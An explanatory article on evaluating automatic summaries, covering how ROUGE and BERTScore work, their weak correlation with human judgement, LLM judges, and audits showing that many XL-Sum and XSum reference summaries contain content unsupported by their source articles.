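# Reference-based metrics, noisy human references and source-based evaluation of summaries

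## What does it mean to score a text against a reference or against its source?

Automatic summarisation software produces a shorter version of a text that keeps its main points. To tell whether a new system is better than the last, researchers score each system's summaries. They can compare a summary with one that a person wrote of the same text, or with the text itself. The two comparisons can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

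The *source* is the text that the system summarises, usually a news article. A *reference* is a human-written summary that researchers treat as the standard, and a *candidate* is an output to be scored. A reference-based metric compares the candidate with one or more references. A source-based metric compares the candidate with the source and needs no reference, so many papers call it reference-free.

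Suppose a local newspaper reports that Harbridge town council voted seven to four to close the outdoor pool at the end of September because it could not afford £2m of repairs. The journalist's one-line summary above the article serves as the reference: "Harbridge will lose its 90-year-old outdoor pool after councillors voted to close it." Candidate A reads: "The town council voted to shut the pool in September rather than pay £2m for repairs." Candidate B reads: "Harbridge will lose its 80-year-old outdoor pool after councillors voted to close it."

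Candidate B has twelve of the reference's thirteen words and Candidate A has three, so a metric that counts shared words scores B much higher. A does better than B when they are judged against the article, because everything in A follows from the article, while B includes an age for the pool that the system made up. The reference has a related fault, since its figure of 90 years isn't in the article either. The journalist may well have known the figure, but a system with only the article would have to guess it.

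### The qualities of a summary

Candidate A is better than B in *faithfulness*, the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Many papers call this factual consistency. A faithful summary can still be bad. "Seven councillors voted in favour and four against" is faithful, but it omits what they were voting on, so it is low in *relevance*, the degree to which a summary contains the main ideas of the source. *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, and *coherence* is how well they fit together.

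This set of four has become common through *SummEval* (2020), a benchmark by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues. Its raters read each news article and then scored its summaries from 1 to 5 on each quality. According to *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021), the benchmark has 100 articles with 17 summaries each, and three experts in summarisation scored all 1,700. For consistency, raters had to check that a summary reproduces the facts accurately and "does not make up untrue information". That wording doesn't cover details like the pool's age of 90 years, which may be true but which nobody could confirm from the article. Under a stricter usage, the age is *unsupported content*, meaning anything in a summary that a reader cannot infer from the source, whether or not it is true. Unsupported content in a system's output is usually called hallucination.

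The four qualities are easier to define than to rate separately. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports that agreement between annotators on this scheme was close to zero in earlier experiments because they struggled to tell the four apart. The study kept only coherence and consistency. Definitions also vary when researchers use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) looked at three papers that had LLM judges rate fluency on SummEval's summaries. One used the original definition but mixed in "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another gave the judge no definition, and the third wrote its own.

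### The assumption behind references

Reference-based scoring came to summarisation from machine translation. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues started from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They said that applying this idea required a numerical measure of closeness and a collection of good human translations. They also suggested that the method would work for summaries, and two years later Lin's *ROUGE* introduced the word-overlap metrics that became standard in summarisation.

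Scoring against a reference is riskier for summaries than for translations. A translator must convey everything in the source, so two good translations share their content and differ mainly in wording. Two good summaries of one article can also differ in content, because each writer decides what to leave out. Papineni and colleagues allowed for variation by using several references for each sentence, but most summarisation datasets have only one per article.

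Closeness to the reference indicates quality only if the reference is faithful to the source. Otherwise a candidate gains by repeating the reference's errors or by making similar ones, as Candidate B did. The reference also has to cover the right content, or a candidate that reports the main point will score lower than one that reports the same side issue as the reference. Finally, the reference has to be better than the candidates. A reference-based score is highest when the candidate is identical to the reference, so a system that writes a better summary is penalized for the difference. A *noisy reference* is one that contains unsupported content, misses the main point, or was not originally written as a summary.

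Researchers disagree about whether human summaries are still better than the machine summaries they are used to grade. In *References Matter* (Casola et al., 2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated human and machine summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, without knowing which was which. The human summaries averaged 4.48 out of 5 for consistency and 4.22 for relevance. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.48 and 4.26, and a small Llama 3 model averaged 4.14 and 4.09, so the human scores fell within the range of the machine scores.

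*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) reported the opposite result with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and for informativeness, a quality close to relevance. They scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the GPT and Claude models' summaries for coherence. The human lead on faithfulness and informativeness grew when the researchers repeated the test with newly written human summaries, which could not have been in any model's training data.

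The later study deserves more weight on the general question because it has stronger models and a wider range of material. But its texts were Chinese fiction, popular science, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union law, so its result is good evidence that human summaries of demanding material can still serve as a standard. It gives much less support for using a line copied automatically from the top of a news page, and many commonly used references are of that kind.

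### Why the practice took hold, and how common it is

Researchers originally developed reference-based metrics to save time and labour. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluations could take weeks or months and required labour that couldn't be reused, while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes to their systems. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a summarisation contest sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, would take over 3,000 hours. Once the references exist, an automatic metric takes almost no time or labour to run. It also gives the same score each time for the same texts, and researchers can adapt it to a new language with little work.

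References became easier to obtain when researchers began to collect them from news websites. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from those two outlets with their accompanying highlights, joined into one text. XSum pairs BBC articles with single-sentence summaries, which *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes as short and *abstractive* (written in new words) rather than *extractive* (copied from the article). XL-Sum does much the same for BBC articles in more than forty languages. Journalists wrote these texts for readers of a news site, and nobody checked at the time whether they would work as a standard for judging summaries written by software.

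Casola and colleagues surveyed the papers with a form of the word "summary" in their titles at the computational linguistics conferences ACL, EMNLP and INLG in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appeared in 79% of them. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that near-synonyms can match, appeared in 44%. Both figures are slight underestimates because the count includes some papers without experiments on system outputs. Researchers who used LLM judges did so without a reference in 66% of cases.

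A larger count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on all kinds of text generation, published from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. LLM judges have mostly been added to older methods rather than replacing them, since automatic metrics stayed at about 95% of papers throughout, and ROUGE and BERTScore still dominated in summarisation.

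Cost no longer explains this very well. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of rating 1,600 SummEval summaries with ChatGPT at $3.20, and the cost of human rating at 10 to 20 times as much. Yang and colleagues blame inertia. Part of their explanation is that the datasets pair each article with one "gold standard" summary, and overlap with it is quick to compute. Habit also seems to play a part. In a sample of 50 papers, they found that the text stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure in 11% of cases for ROUGE and in none for BERTScore.

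### How researchers test a metric

A metric stands in for human judgement, so researchers test it by checking how closely its scores follow human ratings of the same summaries. They usually measure this with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. *System-level* correlation measures how closely the metric's ranking of whole systems matches the human ranking, and *summary-level* correlation does the same for individual summaries of the same article.

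Take three invented systems, A, B and C, that each summarise three articles:

| | Human ratings (A, B, C) | Metric scores (A, B, C) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 40, 30, 20 | 1.0 |
| Article 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 20, 32, 25 | −0.5 |
| Article 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 45, 28, 30 | 0.5 |
| Average over articles | 4, 3, 2 | 35, 30, 25 | 1.0 |

To compute the system-level correlation, we average each system's scores over the articles and then correlate the averages. The metric ranks A above B above C, as the raters did, and the correlation is 1. To compute the summary-level correlation, we correlate the scores within each article and then average the results, which gives (1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.33. The metric therefore ranks the systems correctly even though it is a poor guide to which summary of a particular article is best.

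In the notation of *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), slightly simplified, let *K* be the correlation coefficient, and let *m* and *h* be the metric score and human rating for article *i* and system *j*, with *n* articles and *J* systems. A bar marks an average over articles:

$$r_{\text{system}} = K\big([\bar m_1,\dots,\bar m_J],\ [\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_J]\big)$$

$$r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big([m_{i1},\dots,m_{iJ}],\ [h_{i1},\dots,h_{iJ}]\big)$$

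The early system-level results were impressive. Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. But they compared only three machine systems and two human translators, who scored far above the machines, and the English speakers rated only readability and fluency. Lin tested ROUGE on more systems, and the correlations varied more. For single-document summaries of about 100 words, every ROUGE variant reached at least 0.95 on the 2002 DUC data. On the 2001 data with one reference, the variant that counts single words reached 0.76, and it fell to 0.48 for multi-document summaries.

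Lin's test also left open whether the reference was faithful to the article, which matters a good deal when references are noisy. The human judges at DUC scored each candidate by how much of its content overlapped with one manual summary, which is roughly what ROUGE does by counting. A high correlation therefore showed that ROUGE could approximate a human comparison with a reference. SummEval's raters had the article, so their ratings provide a more independent check.

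Later work also found that the high correlations depended on large gaps between systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins common in published comparisons. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement on these pairs was near 0. At the summary level, Casola and colleagues found weak or no correlation for the reference-based metrics they tested, and the correlations were lower for the outputs of large language models than for those of older systems.

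LLM judges need the same test, but many papers don't run it. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used an LLM judge, 254 compared its scores with human ratings. In the 70 papers the team read by hand, agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

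## How do ROUGE and BERTScore work, and what do they measure?

ROUGE and BERTScore both score a candidate summary by pairing its words with words in the reference. ROUGE pairs only identical words, while BERTScore can pair any two words and gives more weight to pairs that a language model represents as similar.

### ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of metrics that count different units. ROUGE-N counts *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If $c_{\text{ref}}(g)$ and $c_{\text{cand}}(g)$ are the number of times that the n-gram $g$ occurs in the reference and in the candidate, the number of matches is

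$$m_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(c_{\text{ref}}(g),\ c_{\text{cand}}(g)\big)$$

Taking the smaller count prevents a candidate summary from scoring higher just by repeating a word. If the reference has "centre" once, a candidate that has it five times still gets one match.

Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match, recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match, and F1 combines the two. With $N_{\text{cand}}$ and $N_{\text{ref}}$ for the total number of n-grams in each text:

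$$P = \frac{m_n}{N_{\text{cand}}}, \qquad R = \frac{m_n}{N_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m_n}{N_{\text{cand}} + N_{\text{ref}}}$$

Lin designed ROUGE-N as a measure of recall, which works well when every summary has to be about the same length. Without a length limit, a system can raise its recall by writing longer summaries, so papers now usually report F1.

ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the series has $L$ words, precision is $L$ divided by the number of words in the candidate, recall is $L$ divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 combines them as before. ROUGE-L therefore gives some credit for word order.

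Here is a short invented news item with a reference and two candidates:

- **Source:** "The council approved plans for a new forest visitor centre on Tuesday. The centre could open in spring 2015 and create 100 jobs."
- **Reference:** "A £13m visitor centre will open in Sherwood Forest."
- **Candidate A:** "The council approved a new forest visitor centre that could create 100 jobs."
- **Candidate B:** "A £20m visitor centre will open in Sherwood Forest."

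Candidate A shares the words "a", "forest", "visitor" and "centre" with the reference. These are four of A's 13 words and four of the reference's nine, so the ROUGE-1 F1 is 8/22, or 0.36. Candidate B has eight of the nine words and scores 8/9, or 0.89. A and the reference share only one pair of neighbouring words, "visitor centre". Their longest common subsequence is "a visitor centre", because "forest" comes before "visitor" in A but after it in the reference.

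| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Share of the candidate's words that are in the source | 12/13 = 0.92 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

B scores far higher than A on all three ROUGE metrics, but A scores higher when the summaries are compared with the source. The only word in A that isn't in the source is "that", while B adds "£20m", "will" and "Sherwood". The reference would also get 0.67 on this test, because its price and location aren't in the source. Counting source words is only a rough check on faithfulness, though. For example, every word in "The council could create a new forest" appears in the source, but the source doesn't support the claim.

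B's price is wrong even by the standard of the reference, but it is only one of B's nine words. "A £13m visitor centre will open at Sherwood Forest" also scores 0.89, so ROUGE-1 penalises a false price as much as "at" in place of "in". B would have scored 0.94 if it had left the price out. Compared with leaving the price out, a system that guesses it therefore gains 0.06 if the guess is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong.

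### BERTScore

Exact matching also undervalues paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.25 because "cars" is the only word they share. "People like visiting places abroad" has a different meaning but scores 0.44 because it shares two words with the reference.

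BERTScore replaces exact matching with *contextual embeddings*. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, converts each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words as well as on the word itself. It gives "bank" one list in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. (The model splits unusual words into pieces and gives each piece its own list, so strictly BERTScore compares *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.)

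To compare two tokens, BERTScore takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a reference token with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a candidate token with embedding $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert}$$

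BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. This is *greedy* matching: every token takes its best partner, even if another token has already taken the same one. Recall averages the best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision averages them over the candidate's tokens. If $|x|$ and $|\hat{x}|$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{BERT}}\,R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}}+R_{\text{BERT}}}$$

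Suppose the reference is "Councillors close outdoor pool" and the candidate is "Council shuts baths". The two have no words in common, so every ROUGE score is 0. The table gives invented similarities for each pair of words:

| | Council | shuts | baths | Best match for the reference word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| close | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| outdoor | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
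| pool | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Best match for the candidate word** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | |

Recall is the average of the last column, (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.79. Precision is the average of the bottom row, (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.85, and F1 is 0.82. Both "outdoor" and "pool" are matched to "baths", which ROUGE's counting would not allow. Leaving out "outdoor" lowers the candidate's recall only slightly, because "outdoor" still gets 0.60 from the closest word in the candidate.

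An optional step gives more weight to rare words. The weight is the *inverse document frequency* (idf), which depends on how many of the $M$ references in the test set contain the word $w$:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right)$$

Recall then becomes a weighted average, with the weight of each reference token in front of its best similarity:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \text{idf}(x_i)}$$

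Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weighting with the reference "the weather is cold today". "The" has a weight of 1.27 and "is" has 1.82, while "weather", "cold" and "today" have weights of about 8 or 9. Those three of the five words account for 89% of the total weight. The weighting helped in some of the team's tests and made no difference in others, and they left it out of their default recommendation.

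Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, but not on summaries. It did well on translation. For single sentences translated from German to English, its correlation with human ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. The captioning results depended heavily on whether they used recall, precision or F1. Across twelve captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human's, while F1 had a correlation of 0.32 and precision −0.11. Zhang and colleagues recommended F1 overall because it was the most reliable version for translation. They also warned that no configuration was clearly best and that the multilingual model was less stable for languages with little training data, which matters for a dataset like XL-Sum.

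Another of their tests measured how well the metrics tell real paraphrases from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It used pairs of questions with nearly the same words in a different order, like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have a ROUGE-1 score of 1. ROUGE-L fell from 0.74 on ordinary question pairs to 0.54 on the scrambled ones, while BERTScore fell from 0.76 to 0.69. BERTScore is therefore better than ROUGE at detecting when a change in word order changes the meaning, though it still makes many errors at 0.69.

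BERTScore may be no more sensitive than ROUGE to a wrong number. In the visitor centre example, "£20m" and "£13m" are both prices in the same position in the same sentence, so their embeddings are probably close. BERTScore would therefore count the wrong price in B as a near match, while ROUGE-1 gives no credit for it.

### Why raw BERTScores are so close together

BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but in practice scores fall in a narrow range near the top. A note published with the BERTScore software gives the usual range as 0.85 to 0.95 for RoBERTa-large, the BERT-like model that its developers recommend for English. Two random sentences score about 0.83 with this model, according to felixgwu (2023), a collaborator on the project, in a discussion on its GitHub page. A score of 0.85 is therefore barely higher than a summary of some other article would get.

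Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the geometry of the embeddings. If a model places most of its embeddings in roughly the same direction, the cosine between any two of them will be high, even if the words are unrelated. Greedy matching raises the scores further because each token contributes its highest similarity rather than its average, so a word with no real counterpart still gets the score of its closest match. Averaging over tokens then makes the scores of different texts more alike, because most sentences contain some common words that match well.

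The 2020 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues corrects for this by rescaling. For each language and model, they paired up random sentences from a large collection of web pages, a million pairs in all, and took the average score as a baseline $b$. The rescaled recall is

$$\hat{R}_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{R_{\text{BERT}} - b}{1 - b}$$

and precision and F1 work the same way. A text that is no closer to the reference than a random sentence now scores about 0. With a baseline of 0.83, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.12 and a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.71. In an example from the documentation of the BERTScore package, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759.

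Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read. It stretches all the gaps between scores by the same factor, about six in this case, so the ranking of the candidates and the correlation with human ratings stay the same. When comparing papers, a reader who sees two systems at 0.88 and 0.89 can't tell how large the difference is without knowing which model BERTScore used and whether the researchers rescaled the scores.

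### Shared topic or shared information?

A high score could mean that the candidate gives the same information as the reference, or only that it is about the same subject. Deutsch and Roth (2020) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. They observed that both metrics align tokens in the candidate with tokens in the reference. Each aligned pair adds 1 to the score in ROUGE-1 and its cosine similarity in BERTScore, so one can calculate what share of the score comes from each kind of pair.

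Their first analysis used human annotations from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, which had applied the Pyramid Method to its 2008 and 2009 summaries. An expert using this method divides the summaries into small units of meaning and marks the phrases that express each unit. A match between two words reflects shared information if they belong to phrases that express the same unit. On the 2008 data, such matches contributed an average of 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound because ROUGE doesn't specify which occurrences match when a word like "the" occurs several times, and Deutsch and Roth chose the alignment that gave the highest share.

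The second analysis sorted the matches by grammar. Deutsch and Roth treated nouns, verbs, names, numbers and similar words as signs of the topic. They counted a match as information only if a verb matched together with its subject, its object or both. They also counted *stopwords*, common words such as "the" and "on". The shares were as follows:

| Type of match | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
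|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Information | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because one match can belong to several categories. In Deutsch and Roth's example, ROUGE-1 matches "Gavin", "on", "the" and "trampoline" between "Gavin bounced on the trampoline" and "Gavin was jumping on the trampoline". The match on "the" counts both as a stopword and as part of a noun phrase.

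The same example shows why the values in the bottom row are too low. The two sentences say almost the same thing, but "bounced" doesn't match "jumping", so the analysis finds no shared information. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that it also misses information outside the verb, its subject and its object, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist". The 25% and 15% from the Pyramid annotations are better estimates because the experts judged meaning directly.

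Those figures depend on the summaries being scored. A copy of the reference would get nearly all of its score from shared information, while a weak system's summary shares little information with the reference and gets most of its score from incidental matches. The TAC systems date from 2008, and better systems might get a larger share of their scores from shared information. BERTScore's figure is also low partly because it pairs every word with something, and even a poor pair adds a good deal to the total. The results are strong evidence that a middling score is a poor measure of shared information, but weaker evidence about scores near the top of the range.

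The analysis also helps explain how metrics with these faults could have such high system-level correlations. Deutsch and Roth computed a version of ROUGE recall that used only the words in noun phrases and so captured almost nothing about what happened. Its system-level correlation with human ratings on the 2008 data was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. At the summary level, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.49. The better systems in that contest were apparently also better at staying on topic, so a measure of topic was enough to rank them.

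A metric like that becomes less useful once every system stays on topic. Deutsch and Roth compared two systems on CNN/DailyMail, one from 2017 and one from 2019. The newer system's ROUGE-1 score was 7% higher, at 41.9 compared with 39.2. When they counted only matching sets of subject, verb and object, its score was 22% higher, at 7.1 compared with 5.8. ROUGE had understated the relative improvement in content, although this stricter test still detected very little of the reference's information in either system's summaries.

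They found no existing metric that was clearly better than ROUGE at measuring shared information. At the summary level, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both had a correlation of 0.59 with the Pyramid score, a manual measure of shared information. Ten other metrics ranged from 0.35 to 0.63, and all ten correlated more closely with ROUGE-1 than with the Pyramid score. Their correlations with ROUGE-1 are indirect evidence, because several of the ten also count overlapping words and would resemble ROUGE for that reason alone.

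In the visitor centre example, Candidate A's score fits this account well, because its four matches name the subject but not what will happen to it. Candidate B does share information with the reference, namely that a visitor centre will open in Sherwood Forest. Even a metric that measured shared information perfectly would score B higher than A, and the problem in that case is the reference.

### Word overlap with a correct reference

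Overlap scores can also be misleading when the reference is correct. Recent evidence comes from question answering, where the reference is a short factual answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (August 2025) examined how researchers test hallucination detectors, which predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. A common shortcut is to label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is below 0.3.

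The shortcut can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". Recall is perfect, but only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. A model was also asked how many episodes a television season had and replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

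If the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the F1 is $2/(n+1)$, which is below 0.3 when the answer has six or more words. The rule therefore marks any correct answer as wrong if it is a sentence of normal length.

The researchers collected answers from two small 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. They labelled each answer with both ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the reference and the answer. Both models were told to answer as briefly as possible, but often didn't. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct and the judge marked 39.0%. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%.

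They then tested the detectors against both sets of labels. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a random wrong answer than to a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results for Mistral on NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt, include some of the largest drops:

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with LLM judge labels |
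|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's own words were) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies over repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary over repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but that figure divides the drop by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE-based score, the fall is 31%, which is still the largest among the established detectors. Across the three sets of questions, perplexity's average score fell from 0.737 to 0.570 for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama, from 0.715 to 0.725. Semantic entropy's score changed much less than most of the others for both models.

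Answer length, shown in the bottom row, explains much of the difference. With ROUGE labels, it detected hallucinations better than any of the real detectors, because those labels largely reflected answer length. Eigenscore benefited from the same flaw, since its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Length also helped with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer, but it helped much less.

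These conclusions depend on the judge being right more often than ROUGE. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They considered 74% of the answers that the judge flagged as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 40% of those that ROUGE flagged. Each method caught 96% of the answers that the raters considered wrong. The researchers had selected cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a typical sample. Like ROUGE, the judge compared each answer with a reference. Its advantage came from comparing meanings instead of words, so the experiment isn't evidence against using references.

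Without examples in the prompt, BERTScore predicted the judge's labels less well than ROUGE did. Its AUROC was 0.77 for Llama's answers and 0.73 for Mistral's, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE. ROUGE's respectable figures suggest that its problems come partly from the fixed cut-off of 0.3, which AUROC doesn't use.

The effect of length should be weaker for summaries, whose references are usually a sentence or more, but it doesn't disappear. If we cut Candidate A to "A new forest visitor centre", it keeps all four matching words and loses eight others. Its ROUGE-1 F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.57, although it no longer mentions the council's decision or the jobs.

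## How accurate are the human references in XL-Sum and similar datasets?

In most large summarisation datasets, a program chose the references by taking a particular part of each web page and storing it as the summary. XL-Sum is a useful case because several teams have audited it and researchers still use it to rank systems. *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (Rafi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as high quality and reports a new best result on its English articles, with a ROUGE-1 score of 39.1 compared with 37.6 for an earlier model. But in the two audits where people read the English references, 37% of the references in one and about 70% in the other contained something that the article doesn't support.

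### How researchers built XL-Sum

*XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,005,292 pairs of articles and summaries from the BBC. The BBC website had no usable archive, so the researchers used a crawler that started at the homepage and followed links from page to page. The BBC publishes in 43 languages, which are listed as 44 in the dataset because Serbian appears in both Cyrillic and Latin script. English has 301,444 pairs and Scottish Gaelic has 1,101. A later version adds Traditional Chinese, so some audits cover 45 languages.

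BBC articles typically open with one or two sentences in bold. The software took this paragraph as the summary and the rest of the text as the source. It accepted a pair only if:

- the summary was in the first two paragraphs of the page
- bold text and links made up at least 95% of the summary
- the source was at least twice as long as the summary.

The source includes image captions but not the headline. XSum, the older BBC dataset, used the first line of each article as the summary, but Hasan and colleagues found that this line often contained the author's name or the date of the last update.

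The method can produce a good reference. One article describes Yahoo's patent applications for advertising in e-books and mentions that the move could boost the company's shrinking revenues. This fully supports the article's bold paragraph, according to which Yahoo has indicated that it is looking into adverts in e-books to increase its earnings.

But the bold paragraph is also the beginning of the article, and journalists write the rest for people who have just read it. They give a person's full name and job at the top and then use only the surname. When the software separates the opening from the rest, the source loses these details, along with any other facts that appear only in the headline and the opening.

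*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from XSum. The source begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event", then names the runners-up and her other recent medals. According to the reference, Katie Archibald won omnium gold at the European Track Championships in Paris. The source text printed in the paper doesn't include her first name, the type of race, the championships or the city.

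Short articles are especially prone to this problem because they have less text to repeat the details in. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that summaries of XL-Sum articles under 100 words very often contained information missing from the article. Urlana, Surange and colleagues (2022), in *TeSum*, found an extreme case in Telugu, a language of southern India. The "article" is a few lines of text that accompanied a video. It describes people fleeing a city and mourning their relatives, but only the summary names the city as Raqqa, in Syria.

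### What XL-Sum's own annotators found

Hasan and colleagues hired professional annotators to check about 250 article-summary pairs in each of the ten XL-Sum languages with the most speakers. Two annotators answered three yes/no questions about each pair. Does the summary convey what the article is about? If so, does it contain anything inconsistent with the article? And does it contain anything a reader cannot infer from the article? The annotators had to ignore their other knowledge of the subject.

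A summary passed the first question only if both annotators said yes. For the other two questions, one yes was enough to count the summary as having the problem. The team also checked XSum and CNN/DailyMail for comparison.

| Language or dataset | Conveys what the article is about | Contains information that a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | 92.00% | 71.74% |
| Spanish | 84.71% | 42.93% |
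| Russian | 95.65% | 38.64% |
| Portuguese | 88.31% | 38.50% |
| English | 99.66% | 37.37% |
| Hindi | 90.91% | 31.42% |
| Chinese | 93.49% | 29.56% |
| Indonesian | 97.59% | 27.57% |
| Bengali | 91.14% | 26.85% |
| French | 99.20% | 26.72% |
| Arabic | 98.34% | 25.31% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 98.33% | 24.57% |

The references almost never contradicted the article. The annotators found inconsistencies in 1.22% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, in under 0.5% of the Portuguese and Indonesian ones, and in none of the others. But about a third of the XL-Sum summaries included information that wasn't in the article. Over 75% of those had a minor addition, such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One summary mentioned "President-elect Joe Biden" when the article never used the name "Joe", and another spelled out "NHS". On these figures, only about 8% of all XL-Sum summaries had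 just more substantial additions. The share with any substantial addition may be higher, because a summary that adds a first name can also add a place or an event.

The dataset's other quality measures don't reveal the problem. Hasan and colleagues treat a high share of new words as a sign of a good abstractive summary, and 32% of the words in the English summaries don't occur in the article. Some of those words are paraphrases, but "Paris" in the Archibald summary would also count as new. The share in CNN/DailyMail is 13%, partly because its highlights stay closer to the article's wording.

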